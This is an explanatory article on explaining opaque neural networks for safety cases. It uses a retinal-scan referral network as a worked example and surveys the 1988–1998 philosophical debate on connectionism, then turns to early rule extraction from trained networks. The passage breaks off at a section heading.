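# Explanation standards for opaque neural networks in safety-critical deployment

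## What is an opaque neural network, and what is a safety case?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its designers choose a general structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the structure until the program's outputs match the examples well enough. Nobody writes the rule that connects a given input to a given output. The finished network is often opaque, meaning that people cannot understand how it reaches its outputs as well as they need to, even with full access to it.

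Opacity is a particular problem in safety-critical systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adopts a definition of these as systems whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Many industries that build them expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for a neural network has to deal with the fact that the network's developers cannot say exactly why it does what it does. Researchers disagree about whether explanations can supply this missing understanding, and about whether a safety case needs it.

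### A network that reads retinal scans

Eye hospitals use optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that builds a three-dimensional image of the retina with near-infrared light. Someone has to look at each scan and decide how soon the patient should see a specialist. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recommend urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only, for patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In their main system, one network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and a second uses the map to make a recommendation. For comparison, they also trained a single network that goes straight from scan to recommendation, a simpler design that is easier to follow.

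A network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a positive or negative number, its weight. In a simplified picture of the retinal network, each input unit holds the brightness of one of the roughly 29 million points (448 × 512 × 128) in a full scan. Four output units hold the scores for the four recommendations, and the network's output is the recommendation with the highest score. Several layers of hidden units lie between the input and output units. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is the activation of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.

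influence of *i* on *u* = *a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢᵤ

Unit *u* adds up the influences that reach it and applies an activation function to the total. With the simplest kind, a step function with a threshold of 0.65, a total of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and a total of 0.2 leaves it off. Smoother functions give values in between.

The weights start out random, so the first recommendations are worthless until training corrects the weights. If the right answer for a scan is "urgent" but the "urgent" unit reaches only 0.2 when it should reach 1, the error is 0.8. An early training method, the delta rule, changes each weight leading into that unit by the error times the activation of the sending unit times a small constant, the learning rate. With a sending activation of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.04, and the next similar scan will push the "urgent" unit a little higher. For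 weights deeper in the network, a method called backpropagation calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error and carries the correction back layer by layer.

De Fauw and colleagues used a more refined version of this procedure on 14,884 scans. They ran 160,000 rounds of adjustment with eight scans in each, so they used every scan about 86 times, slightly distorted each time. They tested the result on 997 new patients, taking the right answer from each patient's later medical records. The averaged output of five single networks got 5.5 percent of the recommendations wrong, and the two-network system did equally well. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, got 6.7 and 6.8 percent wrong.

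### What the weights leave out

Suppose a clinician wants to know why the single network flagged a scan as urgent. The developers can print every weight and every activation the scan produced, and could in principle redo the calculation by hand. This would derive the output completely and exactly, but it would involve millions of multiplications, none of them labelled "fluid beneath the retina" or anything else a clinician could check against the image.

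Such a network is hard to interpret both because the sum is long and because the network uses distributed representation, which means that it stores information across many units and each unit helps to store many things. The same weights help to flag one patient and clear another, so no single weight has a separate function that someone could look up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such networks often keep working after losing some of their connections, which suggests that they depend little on any single connection.

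De Fauw and colleagues trained five networks, each from different random starting weights and with the scans in a different order, so each ended up with different weights. An explanation of the flagged scan that cited particular weights would therefore apply to only one network, and the clinician would need a separate explanation for each of the other four.

A network may also use categories that people don't have. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that a model's structure may not match the features a human would use for the same decision, so it would be hard to interpret even if people could inspect it. They cite image classifiers that make mistakes when someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. People can therefore have access to a network without being able to explain it, though this doesn't prove that explanation is impossible.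 The inability to get reasons out of weights is also only one of several kinds of opacity.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and rail, aviation, medicine and defence have since taken it up. The most common definition comes from a British defence standard and is reproduced in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Under this definition, a safety case must argue convincingly that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", since showing that a system is safe in general is neither required nor possible.

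*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Most of this reasoning is inductive, so good evidence makes the claim probable but not certain.

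Hawkins works through the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Notes on context specify which pump is meant, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. Here it means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The sub-claims below the top claim are that the makers have dealt adequately with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Engineers keep splitting sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. They usually draw the result as a tree, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for which the reference is the *GSN Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is an alternative.

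A safety case for the two-network retinal system might start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe for sorting new patients with suspected disease of the central retina at Moorfields, on the hospital's main type of scanner. One sub-claim would be that the system rarely sends an urgent patient away. Of the 997 test patients, 252 needed urgent referral, and the system put none of them in the "observation only" group, which is good evidence for the sub-claim. But if the system made this error with one in a hundred urgent patients, a sample of 252 would still contain no errors about 8 percent of the time, so the result supports "rare" much better than "never".

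A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of argument in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. De Fauw and colleagues found a defeater for their own system when they fed it scans from another manufacturer's machine and the error rate rose from 5.5 to 46.6 percent.

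The developers can honestly answer a defeater like that either by narrowing the claim to the original scanner or by changing the system. De Fauw and colleagues retrained the first of the two networks with 152 additional hand-marked scans from the new machine, and the error rate on that machine fell to 3.4 percent (4 of 116 patients). The sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 8 percent. Other defeaters remain open. Before the research began, the team excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases, so the test results provide almost no evidence about very rare diseases. A change of setting also raises doubts. A later trial protocol, *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, provides for running the Moorfields–DeepMind system on scans from high-street optometrists, whose patients may not resemble those of a specialist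 hospital.

A safety case can be worthless. Hawkins recalls that the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Critics of the method, especially the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find what they are looking for. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise a newer concern in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, but a team under time pressure can now use AI tools to generate a coherent case without that understanding. If the system is an opaque neural network, the team may never have understood it in the first place.

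### Requirements, code and tests

In ordinary safety-critical software, much of that understanding takes the form of traceability. The UK Ministry of Defence wants evidence that developers have met every safety requirement, and that each derived requirement can be traced to and from its source. For example, if the insulin pump is required to stop once it has delivered the hourly maximum, an engineer can point to the part of the design that covers this requirement, the lines of code that compare the dose with the limit, and the tests that try to make the pump exceed it. If a pump gives an overdose, an investigator can trace the faulty line of code back to the requirement it was supposed to meet.

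The requirement that the retinal network should flag every scan showing abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina can be traced only to the network as a whole. Nobody can write down what such vessels look like in terms of 29 million brightness values, which is why a network is trained to find them. The 14,884 labelled scans are used in place of a specification, but they give the right answer only for those scans. For every other scan, the result depends on how the network has generalised. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that established ways of assuring software are hard to apply where there is no clear specification in advance.

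Developers can still record why they chose their data and how they labelled it, which McDermid and colleagues count among the things that need explaining. They can also set measurable targets and test against them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests, for instance, measuring how much blur an image network can tolerate, since dirt on a camera lens will blur real images. It also describes mathematical proofs that a trained model has certain properties, but these proofs cover only properties that someone has stated precisely.

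Safety cases are even harder to support for the large models behind chatbots and software agents. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover what these models can do after training, and that an outside supplier may update a model without notice, so the model in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes. They grant that traditional safety cases already dealt with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for the most advanced AI rely too heavily on tests just before release. Aircraft engineers base their case that a plane is safe on design decisions made throughout development, not on the fact that test planes didn't crash. The criticism is fair, but developers of neural networks can't rely on their design decisions to the same extent, because those decisions determine much less of how the product behaves.

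### Explaining and justifying

People who ask for an explanation of a neural network may want different things. A clinician with one flagged scan wants to know what in that scan led to the output, which McDermid and colleagues call a local explanation. A regulator may need a global explanation, an account of what the network responds to across the whole range of scans it could meet. Local explanations don't add up to a global one, since a hundred well-explained scans from one machine may reveal nothing about how the network handles scans from another. A hospital's managers may want a justification, because they need to know whether their staff should rely on the network's recommendations at all.

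McDermid and colleagues insist that explanation methods do not provide justification by themselves. A method may show that a feature of the image strongly influenced the output. People still have to judge whether it should have, which is a question about the choices made in collecting data and training the model.

A correct explanation of a network's output can weaken the safety case for using it. Suppose an analyst finds that a network flagged a scan because of a faint mark left by the scanner in one clinic, which happens to treat sicker patients. That explanation, if correct, would be a reason to switch the network off. Conversely, a long record of good results might justify relying on a network for a narrow task even if nobody can explain any of its outputs. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a record is enough for a safety case.

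Writers in this field define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, use "interpretability" to cover both transparent models, which are simple enough for a person to work through, and explainable ones, which people can understand only by analysing or approximating them afterwards. In the sections below, an *explanation* is an account, given to a particular audience, of why a system behaved or behaves as it does. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can follow a model's own workings. *Explainability* is the degree to which people can get adequate explanations of a system's behaviour by any means, including tools applied after training. A network can be hard to interpret and still be explainable to some extent, but neither property implies that relying on the network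 is justified.

A clinician could ask some newer systems for their reasons. *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis* reports tests of models that take in a retinal scan and produce text. In one test, each model received referral guidelines and had to choose one of three levels of urgency. A model that can write a recommendation can also write a fluent justification for it, even if the justification has nothing to do with how the model reached the recommendation. This raises three questions. Can a neural network accurately explain its own behaviour? What have philosophers and engineers meant, since the 1980s, when they call such networks opaque? And what must an explanation be like before a safety case may rely on it?

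## How did philosophers first argue about explaining neural networks?

In the late 1980s philosophers cared about neural networks mainly as models of the mind. Connectionism, a movement in cognitive science, tries to explain human abilities with networks of simple units. Its main rival was the classical view, which holds that the mind processes symbols by following rules, much as an ordinary computer program does. From about 1988 to 1998 the two camps argued over whether a network could explain anything about thinking, and this often led them to argue about what it would take to explain the network itself.

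### Systematic thought

The most influential attack on connectionism was Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They agreed with connectionists that minds have internal states that represent things in the world, and that a network can imitate a classical computer. The two sides disagreed about how representations relate to each other. One representation can cause another in both kinds of model, but it can be part of another only in a classical model.

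Fodor and Pylyshyn describe two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" connected to a node labelled "A", so exciting the first excites the second. The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The symbol for A on the tape is part of the symbol for "A and B", whereas in the network only the node's label has parts, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. They add that spreading each node over many units wouldn't change this, because having physical parts is different from having parts that mean something.

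Their main argument has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The classical view predicts this, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules.
3. Connectionism doesn't predict it, because a modeller can build a network that has both thoughts or a network that has only one.
4. A theory that fits patchy minds as well as systematic ones doesn't explain why all the minds we meet are systematic.

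Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionism doesn't explain the structure of thought. To support the first premise, they compare speakers of English with people who have memorised a phrase book. A phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn are prepared to bet that animals aren't either. If an animal can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, they expect it can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square. To support the third premise, they imagine a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". A connectionist could wire up that mind as easily as a normal one.

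Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists can't explain systematicity just by adding a rule that all biological networks are systematic, because somebody would still have to say what makes them so. The only mechanism they knew of was classical symbol processing, and if a network runs that, the symbol processing explains the systematicity and the network only implements it. Brian McLaughlin restated this as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009): connectionists either can't explain systematicity, which makes their theory inadequate, or explain it by building a "language of thought" out of units, which leaves them with no alternative to the classical theory.

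Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint is that "it's a network" would be just as good an account of a system that could handle only one of the two sentences about John and the girl. Their argument doesn't depend on how well networks perform, so they could accept that today's language models handle both sentences easily.

The second premise is the weak one. According to the *Connectionism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Hadley pointed out that classical programs can have gaps too. A programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". David Chalmers objected that the argument would rule out systematicity even in a network that implements a classical machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn can partly answer Chalmers, because they always allowed that a network might get its systematicity from the symbols it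 implements. Aizawa's point is the stronger objection. If neither architecture guarantees systematic thought, naming the architecture explains little, and the explanation has to come from the details of a particular system.

### Structure in the pattern

The computer scientist Paul Smolensky thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had underestimated distributed representation. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he argued that the numbers in a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. In his view, the symbolic account of thought is a good approximation to the connectionist one, which is more accurate and applies more widely, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

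In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky also proposed the tensor product representation, a way for a network to store who did what to whom. Each thing (a "filler") and each position in a structure (a "role") has its own pattern of numbers. The method multiplies every number in a filler by every number in its role, then adds up the results for all the filler-role pairs.

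Here is a small example. Let John be (1, 1) and the girl (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (1, 2) and the role of loved one (2, −1). Four units can then hold either thought:

John as lover (1, 2, 1, 2) + the girl as loved one (2, −1, −2, 1) = (3, 1, −1, 3)

The girl as lover (1, 2, −1, −2) + John as loved one (2, −1, 2, −1) = (3, 1, 1, −3)

We can find the lover in (3, 1, −1, 3) by multiplying each pair of numbers by the lover pattern and adding. The first pair gives 3×1 + 1×2 = 5, and the second gives −1×1 + 3×2 = 5. Dividing both by 5, which is the lover pattern multiplied by itself, gives (1, 1), or John. The same steps applied to (3, 1, 1, −3) give (1, −1), the girl. So the two thoughts are built from the same parts in the same way, even though no unit stands for John, the girl or either role.

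Classicists were not satisfied. The Stanford entry credits the philosopher Tim van Gelder with a widely accepted test for sentence-like representations: producing the whole must also produce its parts. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John". But John's pattern (1, 1) does not appear in (3, 1, −1, 3) and has to be calculated from it. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) maintained that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. It is hard to see how an absent part could cause anything. Chalmers, however, had argued in 1990 that networks can process such patterns correctly without extracting the parts.

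The example helps explain opacity, whoever is right about the mind. The four numbers have an exact structure, but only someone who knows the role patterns can read it off. Anyone else sees just 3, 1, −1 and 3. Smolensky chose his patterns, but the developers of a trained network have to discover whatever patterns training has produced.

### A network trained on sixteen sentences

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if human memory were a certain kind of connectionist network. They concluded that beliefs would not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, does not exist. They took no position on whether memory is such a network, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument as a reason to reject connectionism.

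The argument rests on a premise about what people ordinarily mean by a belief. Ramsey and colleagues say that in everyday psychology a belief is a separate item with its own content, and that it can act as a cause while other beliefs have no effect. They call these assumptions propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he slept at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. We normally assume that there is a fact about whether he reached this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

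To show how a network differs, Ramsey and colleagues trained one, called Network A, to judge ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly accepted a new sentence, "Cats have legs", and rejected another, "Cats have scales".

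If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual in this design, Network A has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are fixed numbers that the hidden and output units add to their totals, making 73 numbers in all. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units. "Cats have fur" switches on six of the same eight, and "Fish have legs", which the network must classify as false, switches on four of the eight. The same weights therefore serve many sentences, as in the retinal network, and no weight or unit is dedicated to a single fact. Older models of memory stored each fact as a separate node with labelled links, so a modeller could delete one fact without changing the others.

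Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no separate part of Network B stored the new fact. But networks trained on identical examples can also end up with different weights, as the five retinal networks did, so the added sentence may not account for every difference between A and B.

They drew two conclusions. The first is that, because the network stores all its facts together, it makes no sense to ask whether its stored information about dogs and fur helped cause a particular answer. The second is that "believes that dogs have fur" doesn't pick out a real kind of network. Countless networks could store that fact, and they would have nothing interesting in common when described in terms of weights and units.

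Critics suggested several ways the network might hold separate beliefs. One is that each belief is stored separately in a way nobody has noticed, as a computer can scatter a single sentence across its memory. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out and that it would seriously undermine their argument, but they want to see evidence for it. Another suggestion is that the belief is the pattern on the hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" in Network A was (21, 75, 73, 12). They reply that this pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. A third suggestion is that the belief is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition does last, but there is no obvious way for one disposition to help produce a given answer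 while another doesn't, so the question about Clouseau still has no answer.

### Beliefs, regions and causes

One reply is that everyday psychology places no substantive constraints on how the mind works underneath, as Frances Egan argued in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. On this view, failing to find separate symbols inside Network A is no evidence either way about whether a system like it could have beliefs. But then we may have to give up the idea that one belief rather than another moved Clouseau, unless something besides the architecture determines which one did. A different objection, reported in the Stanford entry, is that feed-forward networks like A and B are too simple to account even for short-term memory, so they are a poor guide to what a mind must lack.

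The philosopher Andy Clark gave a more moderate reply in 1993. He accepted that beliefs may not be causes in any straightforward sense, but thought they can still explain what people do. "The match lit because someone struck it" leaves out the chemistry of combustion, but it is still a good explanation because it supports a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Other things being equal, the match wouldn't have lit if nobody had struck it.

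Clark's idea suggests a way to test the claim that Network A labels "Cats have legs" true because it learned that dogs have legs. A researcher could retrain the network many times without the sentence about dogs. If most of the new networks label "Cats have legs" false, the explanation has some support, even though nobody has found the fact about dogs in the weights.

Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, contrasts two connectionist accounts of how an abstract theory of a task relates to the machinery that carries it out. On Smolensky's "Newtonian" account, the theory describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network doesn't contain knowledge of the theory. On a "rogue" account, the mind has two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them embodies the theory. The difference matters when someone explains a network by a simple rule, because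 the rule may fit most of the network's behaviour even if the network doesn't use it. In that case, there is no reason to expect the rule to hold for unusual inputs.

Smolensky himself replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked at the network in the wrong form. Four hidden activations are hard to interpret as a list, but they are also the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. The output unit weights and adds the four coordinates, so all the inputs that the network accepts lie on one side of a flat boundary. Smolensky argued that regions of such a space can stand for particular beliefs. The regions last as long as the weights do, which deals with the kangaroo problem. They don't obviously deal with the Clouseau problem, because we can learn from a region how the network will treat a sentence, but not which other beliefs helped.

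The geometrical approach does better against the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common. According to the Stanford entry, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare activation patterns in networks with different structures, and networks that had learned the same task had strongly similar patterns. Ramsey and colleagues were right that the weights differ between networks, but the networks can still share something at another level of description.

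Smolensky went on to divide the work between the levels. He held that the causes of behaviour are at the level of units and weights, and that explanations are at the level of symbols. This is awkward, because if the symbolic description isn't about causes, it is unclear what makes it an explanation. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's theory of causation offers a way out. Yablo says that a cause must be proportional to its effect, which means that it must meet four conditions:

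- **Adequate:** where the cause did not happen, the effect would have followed if it had.
- **Enough:** anything more specific than the cause is more than the effect needed.
- **Contingent:** if the cause had not happened, the effect would not have happened.
- **Required:** if something less specific had happened in place of the cause, the effect would not have happened.

Suppose a bolt in a bridge snaps suddenly, and the bridge starts to swing and collapses. If the bolt had snapped slowly, the bridge would have stayed up. The cause of the collapse was therefore the bolt's snapping suddenly. "The bolt snapped" is too general because it leaves out the suddenness that the collapse required. "The steel bolt snapped suddenly" includes an unnecessary detail, since a zinc bolt that snapped suddenly would have done the same damage. All three descriptions refer to the same event and differ only in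 what they imply about other cases.

The same reasoning applies to Network A. If we ask why it accepted "Dogs have fur", the exact pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) is like the steel, because a slightly different pattern would have led to the same verdict. The proportional cause is that the pattern fell within the region for acceptance. If we ask instead why the output was 0.94 and not 0.93, we do need the exact numbers. So descriptions at both levels can identify causes, and which one is better depends on the effect we want to explain. Clark therefore didn't need to deny that beliefs are causes, nor did Smolensky need to reserve causes for the lower level.

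Philosophers can use Yablo's four conditions to rank candidate causes that somebody has already described, but not to find the candidates. Ramsey and colleagues could accept all four and still say that Network A contains nothing that corresponds to a single belief. Somebody would have to examine the network to settle that claim.

### Is a network a theory?

Psychologists had a related worry about whether a network that reads words aloud as people do, and makes the same mistakes, is a theory of reading. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although working with networks may help people develop theories.

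Mark Seidenberg argued in 1993 that connectionist theories can be explanatory because they combine general principles about networks with facts about a particular task, as Goldsmith (1998) summarises in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*. He borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which give a systematic account of a set of findings, and explanatory theories, which derive the findings from a few concepts that people have independent reasons to accept.

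His example was a model of word reading that he and James McClelland had published in 1989. They claimed that people have no separate mental entry for each word, and that a single process handles regular, irregular and made-up words, where the traditional account had two. Some of their claims came from general principles and preceded the modelling, while others emerged from working with the model. Experiments could count against any of these claims, and none is about a particular unit.

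The dispute reached its peak in 1998 in the online journal *Psycoloquy*. Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, compared networks with Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity. Mendel couldn't observe genes, but part of the reason for believing in them was that each gene in his theory was responsible for a particular trait. Green asks what could justify "unit 123" in a connectionist network. Probably nothing could, since the network would do just as well without it. If a network of 326 units predicts some human ability, nobody would conclude that the ability depends on 326 units, because 325 or 350 might have worked equally well. A modeller can claim instead that some network of roughly this type is involved, but Green thinks this is too vague to be of much use.

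Green imagines a historian who trains a network to simulate political revolutions. The network takes in data on the economy, morale and popular ideas, and predicts the outcome of each uprising very well. The historian calls the 72 hidden units between input and output a "distributed representation" of the situation. Green says the historian has learned very little about revolutions, because a simulation adds to our knowledge only if someone can interpret what goes on inside it.

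Green saw one solution, which was to treat the units as literal models of brain cells. Modellers could then use only what neurons are known to do. Most existing networks would fail this requirement, since a typical unit excites some of its neighbours and inhibits others, and few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

Morris Goldsmith, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, thought Green was wrong to look for the theory in the model itself. Scientists put forward theories, and models are tools that help them do it. A modelling project results in an article in which researchers say what they think and why, so the fact that unit 123 has no meaning of its own is no objection. Goldsmith also saw no need to tie the theories to neurons. He used the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.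 Connectionist theories in psychology are mostly about the procedure, so knowledge of the brain may inform them without determining their content.

His best example is a study of deep dyslexia by David Plaut and Tim Shallice (1993). People with this condition, which follows brain damage, may confuse words that look alike when they read aloud, such as "cat" and "cot", or words with related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". An earlier network had made both kinds of mistake after researchers damaged it. To find out which features of the network mattered, Plaut and Shallice varied the definition of the task, the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure, and the way they judged the network's answers, but the pattern of mistakes hardly changed.

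All the versions had formed attractors, and this seemed to be what mattered. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into whenever it starts from a similar one, much as water anywhere in a valley runs down to the same lake. In these networks, each familiar word meaning was an attractor. This helps explain the mixture of mistakes. Words that look alike start the network off in similar places, and related meanings have neighbouring valleys. Damage shifts the ridges between the valleys, so the network can end up at the meaning of a similar-looking word or at a related meaning.

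This is a good answer to Green. He was right that individual units were optional, as Plaut and Shallice's variations show. But the same variations suggested that the networks did need attractors, which could explain what individual units couldn't. Still, if every version formed attractors, comparing the versions can't by itself separate the effect of the attractors from that of anything else they shared. Goldsmith lists three other properties that Plaut and Shallice thought important, including the way the networks learned and the richer meanings assigned to concrete words.

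Green had also complained that modellers generally can't understand how their units produce the right behaviour. Goldsmith called this a caricature. Researchers already had ways to probe trained networks, including some that matched patterns of activity to approximate symbolic descriptions, and he knew of no limit in principle on how far such methods could go. He admitted there was much more to do.

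### Explaining the mind and explaining the network

Green says that a simulation teaches us something only if we can interpret its inner activity. This confuses whether a network explains the mind with whether anyone can explain the network. Network A has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a researcher could tabulate its output for each one and trace every answer through its 73 numbers. It would still be a very poor theory of how people remember facts about dogs. A network that copied a human brain exactly would be an excellent model of the mind, but its makers might understand it no better than they understand other people's minds.

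A safety case depends on whether people can explain the network. The retinal network at Moorfields can be safe without thinking like an ophthalmologist, so it doesn't matter here whether Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about human thought. Their fourth premise still applies. "It learned from thousands of labelled scans" is just as true when the network is right as when it is wrong, so it doesn't explain why the network was wrong about a particular patient.

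The argument about Network A also applies to a network that reads medical scans. A clinician who asks which of the things the network learned made it flag a scan is asking the same kind of question as the one about Clouseau, and Ramsey and colleagues give a reason to suspect that it may have no answer in terms of separate stored facts. Goldsmith's attractors may offer another kind of answer, but they explain a pattern of mistakes across a whole family of networks. To explain why one damaged network misread one word, Plaut and Shallice would have had to trace how the damage moved the ridges around that word. Engineers in the 1990s were also trying a more direct approach, rewriting trained networks as rules that people could read.

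## Can a trained network be rewritten as rules people can read?

Engineers who wanted explanations from neural networks around 1990 had expert systems in mind, an older kind of program that stores its knowledge as explicit rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". When a user asks how an expert system reached a conclusion, it can list the rules it applied. The computer scientist Joachim Diederich wanted networks to offer something similar, because experience with expert systems had convinced him that users wouldn't accept an AI system without explanations. He proposed a method in *An Explanation Component for a Connectionist Inference System* (1990) and discussed the problem more generally in *Explanation and artificial neural networks* (1992).

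Diederich thought this would be hard with ordinary networks because their distributed representations contain no explicit statements to show the user. He therefore turned to connectionist semantic networks, which have an explicit hierarchy of concepts. For example, a user might ask how a network with units for "canary", "bird" and "has wings" concluded that canaries have wings. An explanation component can follow the activation through those units in order and report each step, because every unit has a name. Diederich claimed only that his component could answer a limited class of "how" questions. It depends on concepts that a designer has put into the network, so it can't explain a network like the retinal one, which developed its own.

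### Counting inputs

Other researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces this work to Stephen Gallant, who extracted if-then rules from a simple network in the late 1980s to explain the inferences of an expert system built on it.

A single unit can be easy to rewrite as a rule. For example, a unit might have three inputs, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0). Each input has a weight of 2, the unit's bias is −3, and the unit fires if its total is above zero. With one input on, the total is 2 − 3 = −1. With two it is 1, and with three it is 3. The unit therefore fires exactly when at least two of its three inputs are on, which is a 2-of-3 rule. Ordinary if-then rules would need three lines for this unit (A and B, A and C, B and C) and 252 lines for a 5-of-10 unit.

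Early methods searched for every combination of inputs that would make a unit fire, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra input. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik noticed that the rules from such searches often added up to M-of-N rules, so they looked for these directly. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, they give the example of a unit with seven inputs that fires when its weighted inputs add up to more than 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6, and the other four have weights of about 1. The method has six steps:

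1. Group the inputs with similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop any group that can't affect the result. All four light inputs plus one heavy one come to only 10.5, while two heavy ones come to 12.2, so the light inputs never matter.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
5. Write out a rule for the unit: it fires if 6.1 times the number of A, C and F that are on is more than 10.9.
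6. Simplify the rule to "at least 2 of A, C and F".

The method assumes that each unit is always either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that each hidden unit keeps its meaning during training. To make the second assumption realistic, Towell and Shavlik built rough textbook rules into the network at the start, with a named unit for each idea, then trained the network to correct the rules. They acknowledged that networks with random starting weights would violate the assumptions.

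Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tested the method on two genetics problems. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, among 106 sequences of 57 letters each. Half were promoters, but the textbook rules rejected all 106. The second was to find the boundaries between the DNA a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when it makes a protein. Here the textbook rules got 61 percent right. On both problems, the extracted rules did about as well as the trained network on new sequences.

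Towell and Shavlik reduced a network for recognizing promoters from about 3,000 connections to nine rules. One rule accepts a sequence if at least two of three positions hold the right letter and none of the three holds a forbidden one. The rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore the textbook's conditions on the twist of the DNA, a finding a biologist could investigate. Towell and Shavlik called the nine rules "somewhat murky", but a search through combinations of inputs had produced 322 rules for the same problem, and those were less accurate.

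### Proving a rule

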